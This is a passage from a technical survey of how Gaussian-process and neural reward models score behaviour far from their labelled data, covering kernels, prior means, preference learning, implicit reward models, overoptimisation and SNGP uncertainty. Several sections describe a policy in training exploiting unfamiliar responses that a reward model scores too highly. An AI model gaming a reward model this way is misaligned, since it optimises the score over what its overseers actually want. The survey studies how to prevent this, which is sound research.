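Developers usually estimate ℓ from the data by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded labels averaged over all the functions the Gaussian process allows. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate this in *Regression* with data generated from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the length scale to 0.3 and refitted the other settings, the estimated noise fell to almost nothing. The fitted function then turned sharply to follow small differences between neighbouring points, and its uncertainty grew rapidly away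 from the data. When they set the length scale to 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 and the model treated real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the original settings.

That test works because the data contain points at the distances that matter. The marginal likelihood depends only on the labelled behaviours, so if all the labels are on chat answers, the best-fitting length scale is the one that best explains differences between chat answers. That length scale may not suit the difference between a chat answer and deleting a backup.

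### How far any set of labels can reach

With many labels, small influences could add up to a large one. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on this total influence. The paper studies safe exploration. For example, an engineer tuning a robot controller only tries settings that a Gaussian process rates as safe with high confidence. A setting is safe if its safety score is at least a threshold T.

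The proof needs the kernel to fade with distance: for every δ > 0, there must be a distance r beyond which the kernel value is at most δ. The squared-exponential kernel has this property, and so do the Matérn kernels, a related family that allows rougher functions. Suppose there are N labels with a root-mean-square size of at most 1, the prior mean is 0 and δ is less than s√(v/N). For an input at least r away from every label, the probability that its score reaches T is then at most

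Φ((Nδ/s² − T) / √(v − Nδ²/s²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. As δ shrinks, this limit approaches Φ(−T/√v), which is the probability that the score would reach T if there were no labels at all.

Li and colleagues give an example with ten labels, a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0, in which they fitted a Matérn kernel with a length scale of about 0.126. Their theorem implies that no input more than 0.563 (about 4.5 length scales) from the labels can be rated safe with more than about 98% confidence. The true function had a second safe region more than 0.7 away, so the method could never find it. The limit is a worst-case bound, and the method reached less far in their experiments. They reached the second region by adding data from a related task and modelling the two tasks jointly.

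The theoretical reach grows slowly with the number of labels. For a squared-exponential kernel with v = 1, s² = 0.1, T = 0 and the same confidence level, it is 2.8 length scales for 10 labels and 5.3 for 300,000. Even a huge dataset therefore has a limited reach, as long as the kernel fades with distance and the length scale stays the same.

Returning to the prior isn't always cautious. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and a developer wants to exclude only terrible behaviour, which scores below −2. Without any labels, a behaviour has a 97.7% chance of scoring above −2, so a rule that requires at least 97% confidence would accept every unfamiliar behaviour. Li and colleagues set this case aside as uninteresting for safe exploration, but a developer could easily create it by choosing a low threshold.

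### Kernels that extrapolate

Gaussian processes return to their prior mean only with certain kernels. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, multiplies the matching features of two behaviours and sums the products. *Regression* shows that this kernel corresponds to a score w·x with independent standard Gaussian priors on the weights w. The final layer of an ordinary reward model has the same form if the hidden states stay fixed.

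Suppose each behaviour has a single feature, x, and a rater gives −1 to a behaviour with x = 1. With a prior mean of 0 and a noise variance of 0.1 as before, the predicted score is −0.91x and its variance is 0.09x². The prediction is −9.1 at x = 10, −91 at x = 100, and +9.1 at x = −10. One mildly negative label therefore leads to extreme penalties and large bonuses for behaviours that nobody has judged.

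The standard deviation also grows, from 3.0 at x = 10 to 30 at x = 100. But the mean moves away from zero at the same rate, so it is always three standard deviations below zero. The growing uncertainty therefore doesn't lower the probability the model gives to a negative score, which is 99.9% at both x = 1 and x = 100.

Stan's *Gaussian process regression*, part of the documentation for a statistical programming language, explains that the squared-exponential kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. Such kernels are called stationary, and the linear kernel isn't one of them. Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee reversion. A periodic kernel is stationary, but it gives a high value to any two inputs that are a whole number of periods apart, so a label has as much influence a hundred periods away as nearby. For reversion, the kernel must fade with distance, as Li and colleagues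 assume it does.

The features also affect whether a score returns to the prior mean. If a developer rescales every feature vector to length 1, x·x′ becomes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and can't exceed 1. A behaviour whose feature vector is at right angles to all the labelled ones has a kernel value of 0 with each of them, so its score returns to the prior mean even though the kernel is linear.

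### Choosing where the score returns to

The kernel controls how quickly the labels lose influence with distance, and the prior mean sets the score that predictions return to. In the first example, changing the prior mean from 0 to −2 moves the predictions at one, two and three length scales to −1.45, −1.88 and −1.99. The kernel and the variances stay the same, but the model now gives unfamiliar behaviour a low score by default.

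The −1 label lowered its neighbours' scores when the prior mean was 0, but it raises them when the prior mean is −2, because −1 is above that mean. A label shifts the predicted scores according to its difference from the prior mean. If the prior mean were −1, the label would leave every prediction at −1 and only reduce the variance.

Many applications routinely set the prior mean to 0. Rasmussen and Williams do so mainly to simplify the notation, and Li and colleagues say that normalised data usually justify it. Normalising typically includes subtracting the average label, so 0 then represents the average labelled behaviour. If 90% of the labels are −1 and 10% are +1, the average is −0.8, and a model that returns to 0 after normalisation returns to −0.8 on the raters' scale. If the developer had mostly collected examples of good behaviour, reversing those proportions, the model would return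 to +0.8.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* gives the formula for a constant prior mean, but the prior mean m(x) can also differ between behaviours. A developer could set it to 0 for text answers and −2 for actions that delete files. This would give the whole class of file-deleting actions a lower prior score without labelling any of them, provided the features distinguish the two classes.

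### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of numerical labels. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to this kind of data. They assume that each item has a latent score f, one that nobody observes directly, and put a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 on these scores. To model a rater's choice, they add Gaussian noise of variance s² to both scores and assume that the rater picks the higher one. This gives the probit likelihood,

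P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2·s)).

It plays the same role as the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model and has a very similar shape. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two noisy scores has twice the noise variance of a single score.

Numerical labels with Gaussian noise lead to exact formulas because a Gaussian prior multiplied by a Gaussian likelihood gives another Gaussian. The probit likelihood isn't Gaussian in the scores. If a beats b, it lowers the probability of functions that score b higher and leaves the others nearly unchanged, which makes the posterior lopsided. Chu and Ghahramani replace this distribution with a Gaussian that is easier to work with, a method called the Laplace approximation. They first find the most probable scores by minimising

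−Σ log Φ(z) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The sum runs over the comparisons, and z is the winner's score minus the loser's, divided by √2·s. The first term penalises scores that make the recorded choices improbable, and the second penalises scores that are improbable under the prior. The problem is convex, so any minimum the search finds is the global one. The most probable scores become the centre of the approximating Gaussian, and the curvature at that point determines the Gaussian's spread.

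For example, suppose that *a* has beaten *b* once, the two are far apart in feature space, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. The most probable scores are +0.36 for *a* and −0.36 for *b*. Given these scores and their uncertainty, the approximation gives a 65% probability that the next rater will pick *a*, close to the exact answer of 67% for this small case.

The predicted probability that a rater prefers c to d is

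Φ((μ(c) − μ(d)) / √(2s² + V)),

where μ is the posterior mean and V is the posterior variance of the difference between the two scores. If both behaviours are far from every labelled one, both means are 0 and the prediction is Φ(0), or 50%, whatever the variance. V then shows how much is unknown. It is about 2 if c and d are also far from each other, so either could turn out to be much better. If c and d are almost identical, V is close to 0, because they should have nearly the same score even though nobody knows what that score is.

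An unfamiliar behaviour's predicted chance of winning depends on which familiar behaviour it is compared with. In the example it has a score of 0, so the model predicts a 43% chance that it would beat a and a 57% chance that it would beat b. When the available familiar options have all lost their comparisons, a search for the highest score will therefore choose a behaviour that nobody has judged.

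To make the default score pessimistic, a developer needs a prior mean that is lower for unfamiliar behaviour than for familiar behaviour, some labels on an absolute scale, or a separate penalty for uncertainty. Lowering the prior mean by the same amount everywhere doesn't work, because comparisons only give information about differences between scores, so every predicted preference stays the same.

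Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five standard datasets, using numerical values such as house prices to decide which item in each pair was preferred. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000, repeating this 20 times for each dataset. The Gaussian process made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine, an established method for the task, on three of the datasets. The largest improvement was from 15.3% to 12.1%. Giving each feature its own length scale reduced errors on the Boston housing data from 12.9% to 10.4%, but didn't clearly help elsewhere. On a sixth dataset, of medical documents ranked by relevance, the two methods were about equal. For this dataset they used a linear kernel on word-frequency vectors scaled to length 1, so documents that shared no words had a kernel value of 0. In all of these tests the training and test pairs came from the same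 collection, so the results support the method's accuracy only on items similar to those it was trained on.

Computing the exact predictions takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct items, however many comparisons there are. This saves a lot of computation when people compare the same few hundred items repeatedly. But in language-model training, nearly every comparison involves two new responses. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons can contain 600,000 responses, so K would have 360 billion entries. Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation for a robot-arm dataset with 44,484 examples, and a Gaussian process trained on language-model comparisons needs one too.

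Later researchers built on the same approach. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, used a zero-mean prior and a variant of the probit likelihood to infer rewards from records of an agent's decisions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) develops a common framework that also covers options too similar to tell apart and people who have several conflicting goals.

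### Anchoring zero at a reference behaviour

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used comparisons to teach robots what people want, and they fixed the zero point explicitly. They choose a reference behaviour x₀, require its score to be 0, and use the kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|²) − exp(−θ|x − x₀|² − θ|x′ − x₀|²),

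where θ equals 1/(2ℓ²). If x is the reference behaviour, the two terms are equal and the kernel is 0, so the reference has a score of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. Far from the reference, the second term vanishes and leaves the ordinary squared-exponential kernel. The result is the same as starting with an ordinary Gaussian process and giving it one noise-free label of 0 at x₀.

The anchored kernel also affects what the model predicts for unfamiliar behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues say that the reference can be arbitrary and that fixing its score adds no assumption, since shifting every score by a constant changes no preference. But suppose the reference beats b once, the two are far apart, and the variances are the same as before. With the ordinary kernel, the reference scores +0.36, and an unfamiliar behaviour has a 43% chance of beating it. With the anchored kernel, b scores −0.43 while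 the reference and the unfamiliar behaviour both score 0, so the model gives the unfamiliar behaviour a 50% chance of beating the reference. That prediction would stay the same if the reference won a thousand comparisons.

The choice of reference therefore strongly affects scores outside the labelled region. If the reference is "do nothing", the model scores unfamiliar actions, on average, about the same as doing nothing, which many people would consider neutral. If it is the best behaviour anyone has found, the model scores unfamiliar actions, on average, about as highly as that behaviour.

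The experiments test whether the method learns flexible preferences from few comparisons. One simulation showed a car with another vehicle cutting in, and the other showed a robot tossing a capsule into baskets. Two to four hand-picked features described each behaviour. Simulated users answered up to 200 questions according to a hidden scoring function plus noise. The Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model when the hidden function was quadratic. When the function was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing the most informative questions worked better than choosing questions at random.

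Ten people then taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each gave eight targets different values from 2 to 9, which the robot could learn only from the person's choices between pairs of shots. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each of three methods got 15 comparisons per person, and another five, chosen at random, served as a test. The participants also rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

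| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear model's low rating illustrates a practical problem with unlimited extrapolation. If faster shots seem better, a linear score keeps rising with speed, so the model's best shot is always near a corner of the range the robot can reach. It could find a favourite target near the edge but not one in the middle, whereas the Gaussian process could give the middle the highest score. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test comparisons in total, although the differences are statistically significant.

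In the simulations, the test behaviours came from the same distribution as the training behaviours, and in the golf study every shot was within the robot's normal range. The experiments therefore show the advantage of a flexible kernel inside the labelled region. They do not test the return to neutral outside it, which follows from the mathematics. Bıyık and colleagues also warn that the method scales poorly with the number of features and that people still have to design those features. The golf model describes a shot only by its speed and angle, so if a child walked onto the green, a familiar shot would keep its usual score and low variance.

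## What ordinary reward models do far from their data

Most reward models for language models are themselves language models with a linear head. Unlike with a Gaussian process, their developers choose neither a prior mean nor a length scale. Far from the labelled examples, their scores could still return to a default if training happened to have that effect. The mathematics of the linear head gives no reason to expect this, but experiments with other neural networks have found something similar.

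### What one comparison does to an unseen behaviour

Suppose a rater prefers response a to response b, and training changes only the head's weights w. The score is r = w·h and the loss is −log p, where p = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Differentiating the loss with respect to w gives −(1 − p)(h(a) − h(b)). A training step of size η moves w the opposite way, so it adds η(1 − p)(h(a) − h(b)). The score of any other behaviour z then changes by

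η(1 − p) × h(z)·(h(a) − h(b)).

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and points out that the wording of z affects the change in its score only through its hidden state, h(z). The score rises if h(z) has a larger dot product with the preferred response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The change is small if the model already expected the rater's choice, because 1 − p is then close to 0.

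The dot product is a linear kernel, so a label's influence grows with the length of h(z) and doesn't fade with distance from the labelled responses. Response c, whose hidden state was (3, −1), gained 0.67 from one comparison of a and b. A response at (30, −10) would gain 6.7 and one at (−30, 10) would lose 6.7, although both are much further from a and b than c is. Llama and Qwen models rescale the hidden state just before the head, which limits its length and therefore the size of the effect, but doesn't make the effect shrink with distance.

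Training on a and b would not change the score of a response at (1, −2), because its hidden state is at right angles to the difference between a and b. If the hidden state were at right angles to every labelled difference, the response would keep its score from before training, which is random. According to Hong and colleagues, the head typically starts with random weights of variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden state. If those entries have a typical size of 1, the untrained score has a standard deviation of about 1. It would average 0 over many reward models with different starting weights, as it would in a Gaussian process with a linear kernel and a prior mean of 0. But a developer who trains one reward model gets one random draw, and cannot tell from the score that the labels did not affect it.

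Few real behaviours would be unaffected by the labels. A hidden state has a few thousand entries and a large dataset has hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the labelled differences cover practically every direction. Nearly every label therefore has some effect on the score of nearly every behaviour, whether or not the label is relevant to it.

Developers usually train the hidden states along with the head. For a small step, the change in z's score is then

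η(1 − p) × g(z)·(g(a) − g(b)),

where g(z) lists how sensitive z's score is to each weight in the whole network. For the head's weights, these sensitivities are the entries of h(z), so the earlier formula survives as one part of the sum. The other parts depend on the network's architecture, and Razin and colleagues describe them as harder to interpret. They trained all the weights in their experiments and got the results that the head-only formula predicts, so they conclude that the extra terms don't cancel its effect. Nothing in the longer formula makes a label's influence shrink with distance either.

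### Scores implied by a language model's own probabilities

A reward model doesn't need a separate head. Any language model that has had further training implies a score for response y to request x,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy and β is a constant. DPO, the method Plaut used, trains a policy by fitting this implicit score to preference labels. Unlike the score from a linear head, the implicit score has a built-in zero: a response scores 0 if training has left its probability unchanged.

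An explicit reward model, which has a reward head, and an implicit one can share the same starting model, labels and loss, but several teams had found that implicit reward models rank unseen responses less accurately. One suggested reason was that an implicit reward model also has to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to learn this. An implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), so if that probability starts out very small, it can stay very small.

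An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model couldn't generate a single valid route, but it picked the valid one in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model.

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words of a response. Suppose a language model answers a request with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, and a rater prefers "Yes" to "No". If the hidden states stay fixed, training raises the model's raw output for "Yes" by s, lowers it for "No" by s and leaves it unchanged for "Sure". Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a small step raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.6s and lowers that of "No" by 1.4s. It also lowers that of "Sure" by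 0.4s, although "Sure" means the same as the answer the rater preferred. An explicit reward model would probably raise the score of "Sure", since its hidden state should resemble that of "Yes".

A rare answer such as "Nope" would also fall by 0.4s, so this training never separates "Sure" from "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove this more generally for single-token responses and fixed hidden states. However long training lasts, an implicit reward model ranks pairs of tokens absent from the labelled responses no better than chance. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states of good and bad answers differ in a consistent direction.

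In a controlled experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on requests that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four handwritten agreeing answers were labelled as preferred and four disagreeing ones as rejected. Both types of model ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The same thing happened to "Sure" in the example.

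The differences were smaller on ordinary datasets. The team trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, and then on RewardMATH, a set of maths answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
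| | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models handled new wording better, but those trained on chat did ten points worse than the implicit ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work. So explicit models aren't the safer choice for every kind of unfamiliar behaviour.

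In the last row, accuracy is near chance for both types, but this could happen in two ways. A reward model that gives all unfamiliar answers nearly the same score would get about 50% and do little harm in training. A model that gives them large scores with random signs would also get about 50%, but a policy could exploit it. The sizes of the score gaps would distinguish the two, but the paper divides each gap by the spread of scores in its test set, which would hide a drift of all the scores towards one value.

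### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed such a drift in other neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they found that predictions often approach a fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. If the loss is squared error, this is the average training label. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

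The team trained networks on seven image datasets, which included everyday objects, animals, skin lesions and faces, and on one dataset of Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on noisy or blurred images, on sketches and other renderings of the same objects, on new subtypes of animal, and on reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

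The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, after training, each layer's weights respond strongly only to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces a hidden state that lies partly outside those directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result than a familiar input would, and this shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. Second, the bias terms alone produce an output close to the best constant prediction. Training favours this because only the biases add the same amount for every example.

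Kang and colleagues checked both parts on small image networks. When they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the signal in the later layers got weaker and moved out of the weights' main directions. Setting the signal near the end of the network to zero gave nearly the same output as the best constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same weakening, and adding normalisation layers to the small networks made little difference. They also proved that, in a simplified type of deep network, a signal keeps its size through all the layers only if it lies in a very narrow set of directions.

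A developer can use this drift to make a system cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for assigning a picture to each of ten classes. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming a given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the pictures got noisier, the predicted rewards for the classes moved towards −3.5, below the 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier kept naming classes because its best constant prediction includes no option to decline. The system's caution came from the choice of labels and loss, without any estimate of uncertainty.

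Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. A digit classifier's predictions were further from the constant on images deliberately altered to fool it than on normal images, and the signal inside the network was stronger. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its estimates drifted towards the average if the faces were blurred but away from it if they were speckled with noise. It guessed higher ages for speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

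Both exceptions matter for reward models. A policy in training searches for high-scoring responses, which is closer to a deliberate attack than to random noise, so it will tend to find the unfamiliar responses whose scores haven't drifted back. The speckled faces show that this can happen without any search if an unfamiliar input has a lot of some feature the network has learned to count. In a reward model, length could be such a feature.

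### The best constant for comparisons

Ordinary reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, for which every constant score gives the same loss. If every response scores C, the gap between any two scores is 0, each predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, per comparison. A bias term in the output head adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the gap, so training on comparisons leaves it at its starting value.

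If the drift occurs in reward models, two equally unfamiliar responses to a request should get similar scores. But the labels don't determine how high those scores are. If they are higher than the scores of familiar responses, a best-of-N search will pick an unfamiliar response whenever there is one. If they are lower, the search will almost never pick one.

Kang and colleagues didn't test networks trained on comparisons. What they call a reward model learned numerical rewards through squared error, which does have a unique best constant. Their evidence on text is also limited to a single small language model, and they kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the test set more unfamiliar. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so its predictions on those reviews might have been closer to the constant anyway.

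The mechanism may not carry over unchanged, because Llama models have no bias terms and restore the hidden state to a standard size just before the head, which would undo much of any earlier shrinking. A simple test would be to measure a trained reward model's undivided score gaps and average score on less and less familiar requests. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report such a test.

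### Hidden states that spread out

Hong and colleagues trace overoptimisation to the lengths of the hidden states, a problem almost opposite to the shrinking that Kang's team found. They write the score as

r = |w| × |h| × cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the weights and the hidden state. The loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to its starting value of about 1, so training widened the gap mainly by changing the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of the two responses grew during training, and so did its variation from pair to pair, with some pairs ending up very far apart. The team argues that the reward model becomes overconfident as a result, and that its scores depend too much on how long a hidden state happens to be.

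The experiments tested this in four cases: new answers from the same language models to the same requests, new requests, new answering models, and new requests answered by new models. Training used 51,200 comparisons of answers from 17 language models, and four other models supplied the new answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, took the place of human raters.

Answers from new models reduced a standard reward model's agreement with ArmoRM more than new requests did. When only the requests were new, the two reward models' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.705 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When the answers also came from new models, this fell to 0.587. Without ties, these figures mean the two agreed on about 85% and 79% of pairs. The loss is modest, but the new answers came from ordinary chat models, so they weren't very different from the answers in the training data.

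To limit the spread, the team adds a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. Training processes the comparisons in batches, and the penalty is

λ × (average score of all the responses in the batch)²,

where λ sets its strength. The paper explains that the penalty restrains extreme scores, and it prints a gradient for each response that is proportional to that response's own score. But this doesn't follow from the formula. The formula contains only the batch average, so its gradient pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. A batch with scores of +10, −10, +10 and −10 has an average of 0 and no penalty at all.

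The penalty can still reduce the variance, V, of the pair averages, where a pair average is the mean score of the two responses in a comparison. For random batches of B comparisons, the expected squared batch average equals the square of the overall mean plus V/B. So the penalty discourages the reward model from giving all the answers to one request high scores and all the answers to another low scores, a difference that the comparisons don't constrain. It doesn't discourage large gaps between two answers to the same request. The hidden-state lengths did vary much less in the penalised models, and their range was similar in all four cases.

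The penalised reward models agreed best with ArmoRM in every case. Three alternative losses gave mixed results:

- A loss that stops rewarding a gap once it is wide enough sometimes beat the standard one on answers from new models.
- A loss that adds separate pressure to push preferred responses above zero and rejected ones below it did consistently worse than the standard one, as the team had predicted.
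- Dividing each gap by the size of the scores, which removes the influence of hidden-state length, did worst of all relative to expectations, falling behind in every case.

The last result is hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, and Hong and colleagues take it to mean that the lengths carry some useful information. The losses also differ in ways other than their effect on hidden states, so the comparison doesn't prove that spread is the main cause of overoptimisation.

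The penalty also helped in policy training. With a standard reward model, the policy's score from ArmoRM stopped improving halfway through, while with a penalised one it kept rising. The team then trained a larger reward model (8 billion parameters) on a stronger set of comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups response pairs by difficulty. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

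| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs and reduced it on easy ones, leaving the total unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy performs. A policy trained with the λ = 0.001 model gave answers 39% shorter than one trained with the unpenalised model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. Another team published the unpenalised model, so other differences in training may account for some of these results.

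### Centring and reversion

A reward model whose scores average 0 in every batch can still give extreme scores elsewhere. Suppose each response has a single feature x, the labelled responses are at x = 1 and x = −1, and the reward model has learned r = 2x. The labelled scores are +2 and −2, so their average is 0 and the penalty does not change them. But a response at x = 10 scores +20. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 and a prior mean of 0 would score it almost exactly 0. The penalty depends only on the responses in the batch, not on how far a new response is from them.

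Centring does, however, make the best constant score unique. With the penalty, a constant score of C has a loss of log 2 + λC², which is lowest at C = 0. If reward models drift towards their best constant as other networks do, a penalised one should drift towards 0, while an unpenalised one could settle at any constant. Hong's team didn't measure how scores change with distance from the training data, so this is only a prediction. Even if it is right, an unfamiliar behaviour would outscore roughly half of the labelled responses, because their average score is 0.

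## Adding distance-aware uncertainty to language-model reward models

A Gaussian process would make a reward model's scores return to neutral far from the labelled responses, which ordinary training doesn't reliably do, but an exact one takes too much computation. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of labelled responses, so going from 6,000 responses to 600,000 takes a million times as long. Hidden states also change at every training step, so a developer who trained the language model and the Gaussian process together would have to recompute the whole table of kernel values each time. Researchers use substitutes that need less computation. Far from the labelled responses, some substitutes pull the predicted score back towards a default, while others leave the score unchanged and only increase the uncertainty estimate.

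### The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) for image and text classifiers. SNGP is a single network designed to become more uncertain as an input gets further from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between two classes, so it can be confident about an input that is far from every training example.

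They argue for distance awareness from the worst case. If the right answer for an input outside the training domain could be anything, the safest prediction is an even split between the possible answers. They prove this for the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and for a family of similar measures. With two responses to choose from, a 90% prediction loses 0.81 when it is wrong, while a 50% prediction always loses 0.25. In the longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues concede that this is conservative, because new inputs are often related to familiar ones.

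SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer. Each hidden layer in a transformer adds a correction c(x) to its input x, so its output is x + c(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much c(x) can change when x changes. It measures the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a set limit. If c has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1, the distance between two inputs after the layer is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance before it. This is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same hidden state.

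The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. Liu and colleagues don't aim to preserve distances strictly, since a network has to discard some information to be useful, and they recommend a looser limit.

The new output layer replaces the kernel with random features. It turns a hidden state h into a list of D numbers,

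φ(h) = √(2v/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where v is the prior variance, W is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers and b is a list of random angles. Training never changes W or b. Each entry of φ is a wave that runs across feature space in a random direction. Two nearby hidden states are at almost the same point on every wave, so the dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) is close to v. Two distant ones are at unrelated points, and the products average out to about 0. Averaged over the random draws, the dot product is exactly the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1.

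The output is then g(h) = β·φ(h), a linear model with D weights. The length of φ(h) is limited, so g(h) can't keep growing as the hidden state h gets longer.

The last step is a Laplace approximation, the same kind of approximation that Chu and Ghahramani used for comparisons. After training, one more pass through the data computes

Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over examples of p(1 − p) φφᵀ,

where p is the model's prediction for an example and τ sets the strength of the prior. The variance of g at a new input is φᵀΣφ. Each example removes uncertainty along its own φ, and it removes most if the model was undecided about it, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.05 at 95%. With 4,096 random features, Σ has about 17 million entries no matter how many labels there are.

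With random features, the mean and the variance return only approximately to their prior values. For v = 1 and D = 4,096, the kernel value between two distant inputs is typically about 0.016 in size instead of 0. This error is negligible for one label, but thousands of labels share the same 4,096 weights, so the errors can add up.

Liu and colleagues use a toy problem, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents, to show why the method needs both changes. Spectral normalisation alone left the classifier confident far from the data. When they used only the new output layer, the classifier was still overconfident in places because the hidden states had collapsed. Its confidence was low away from the crescents only when they combined the two changes.

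### A reward model that reads both responses

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied SNGP to human preferences. They argue that uncertainty about the score of a single response is ill-posed, because comparisons don't determine the score's zero point. Differences between several models' scores may therefore reflect only different zero points, and it is unclear what prior to put on a quantity that even infinite data wouldn't determine.

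They avoid the problem with a pairwise reward model, which reads the request and both responses together and returns one number, g, for the gap between the responses. Predicting the winner of a pair is an ordinary classification problem with a definite answer wherever there are data. To keep the order of the responses from affecting the result, they train on each pair in both orders and average the two predictions when testing.

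The objection is right about single scores, but it doesn't rule out models that score each response separately. Chu and Ghahramani's method scores responses this way and still gives the difference between two scores a well-defined variance. It also guarantees consistent rankings, whereas a pairwise model can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

The uncertainty enters through a division. The predicted probability that the first response wins is

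sigmoid(g/u), with u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

If g is 2, the prediction is 88% when u is 1, 73% when u is 2 and 50.5% when u is 100. Dividing g by u moves the prediction closer to 50:50 but can't change which response the model favours. The formula approximates the average of the sigmoid over the plausible values of g. The standard approximation sets λ to π/8, or about 0.39, but Xu and colleagues set it to 10, which moves predictions much closer to 50:50.

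This gives reinforcement learning a neutral point that nobody has to choose. The team's training method samples several responses to a request and rewards each one by its average predicted gap over the others. Suppose response a beats b by 2, and response d is so unfamiliar that its predicted gap with each of them is about 0. Then a gets +1, b gets −1 and d gets 0, so this update doesn't push d's probability up or down. Scoring each response separately couldn't produce these gaps, because d's score can't match both a's and b's when those differ by 2.

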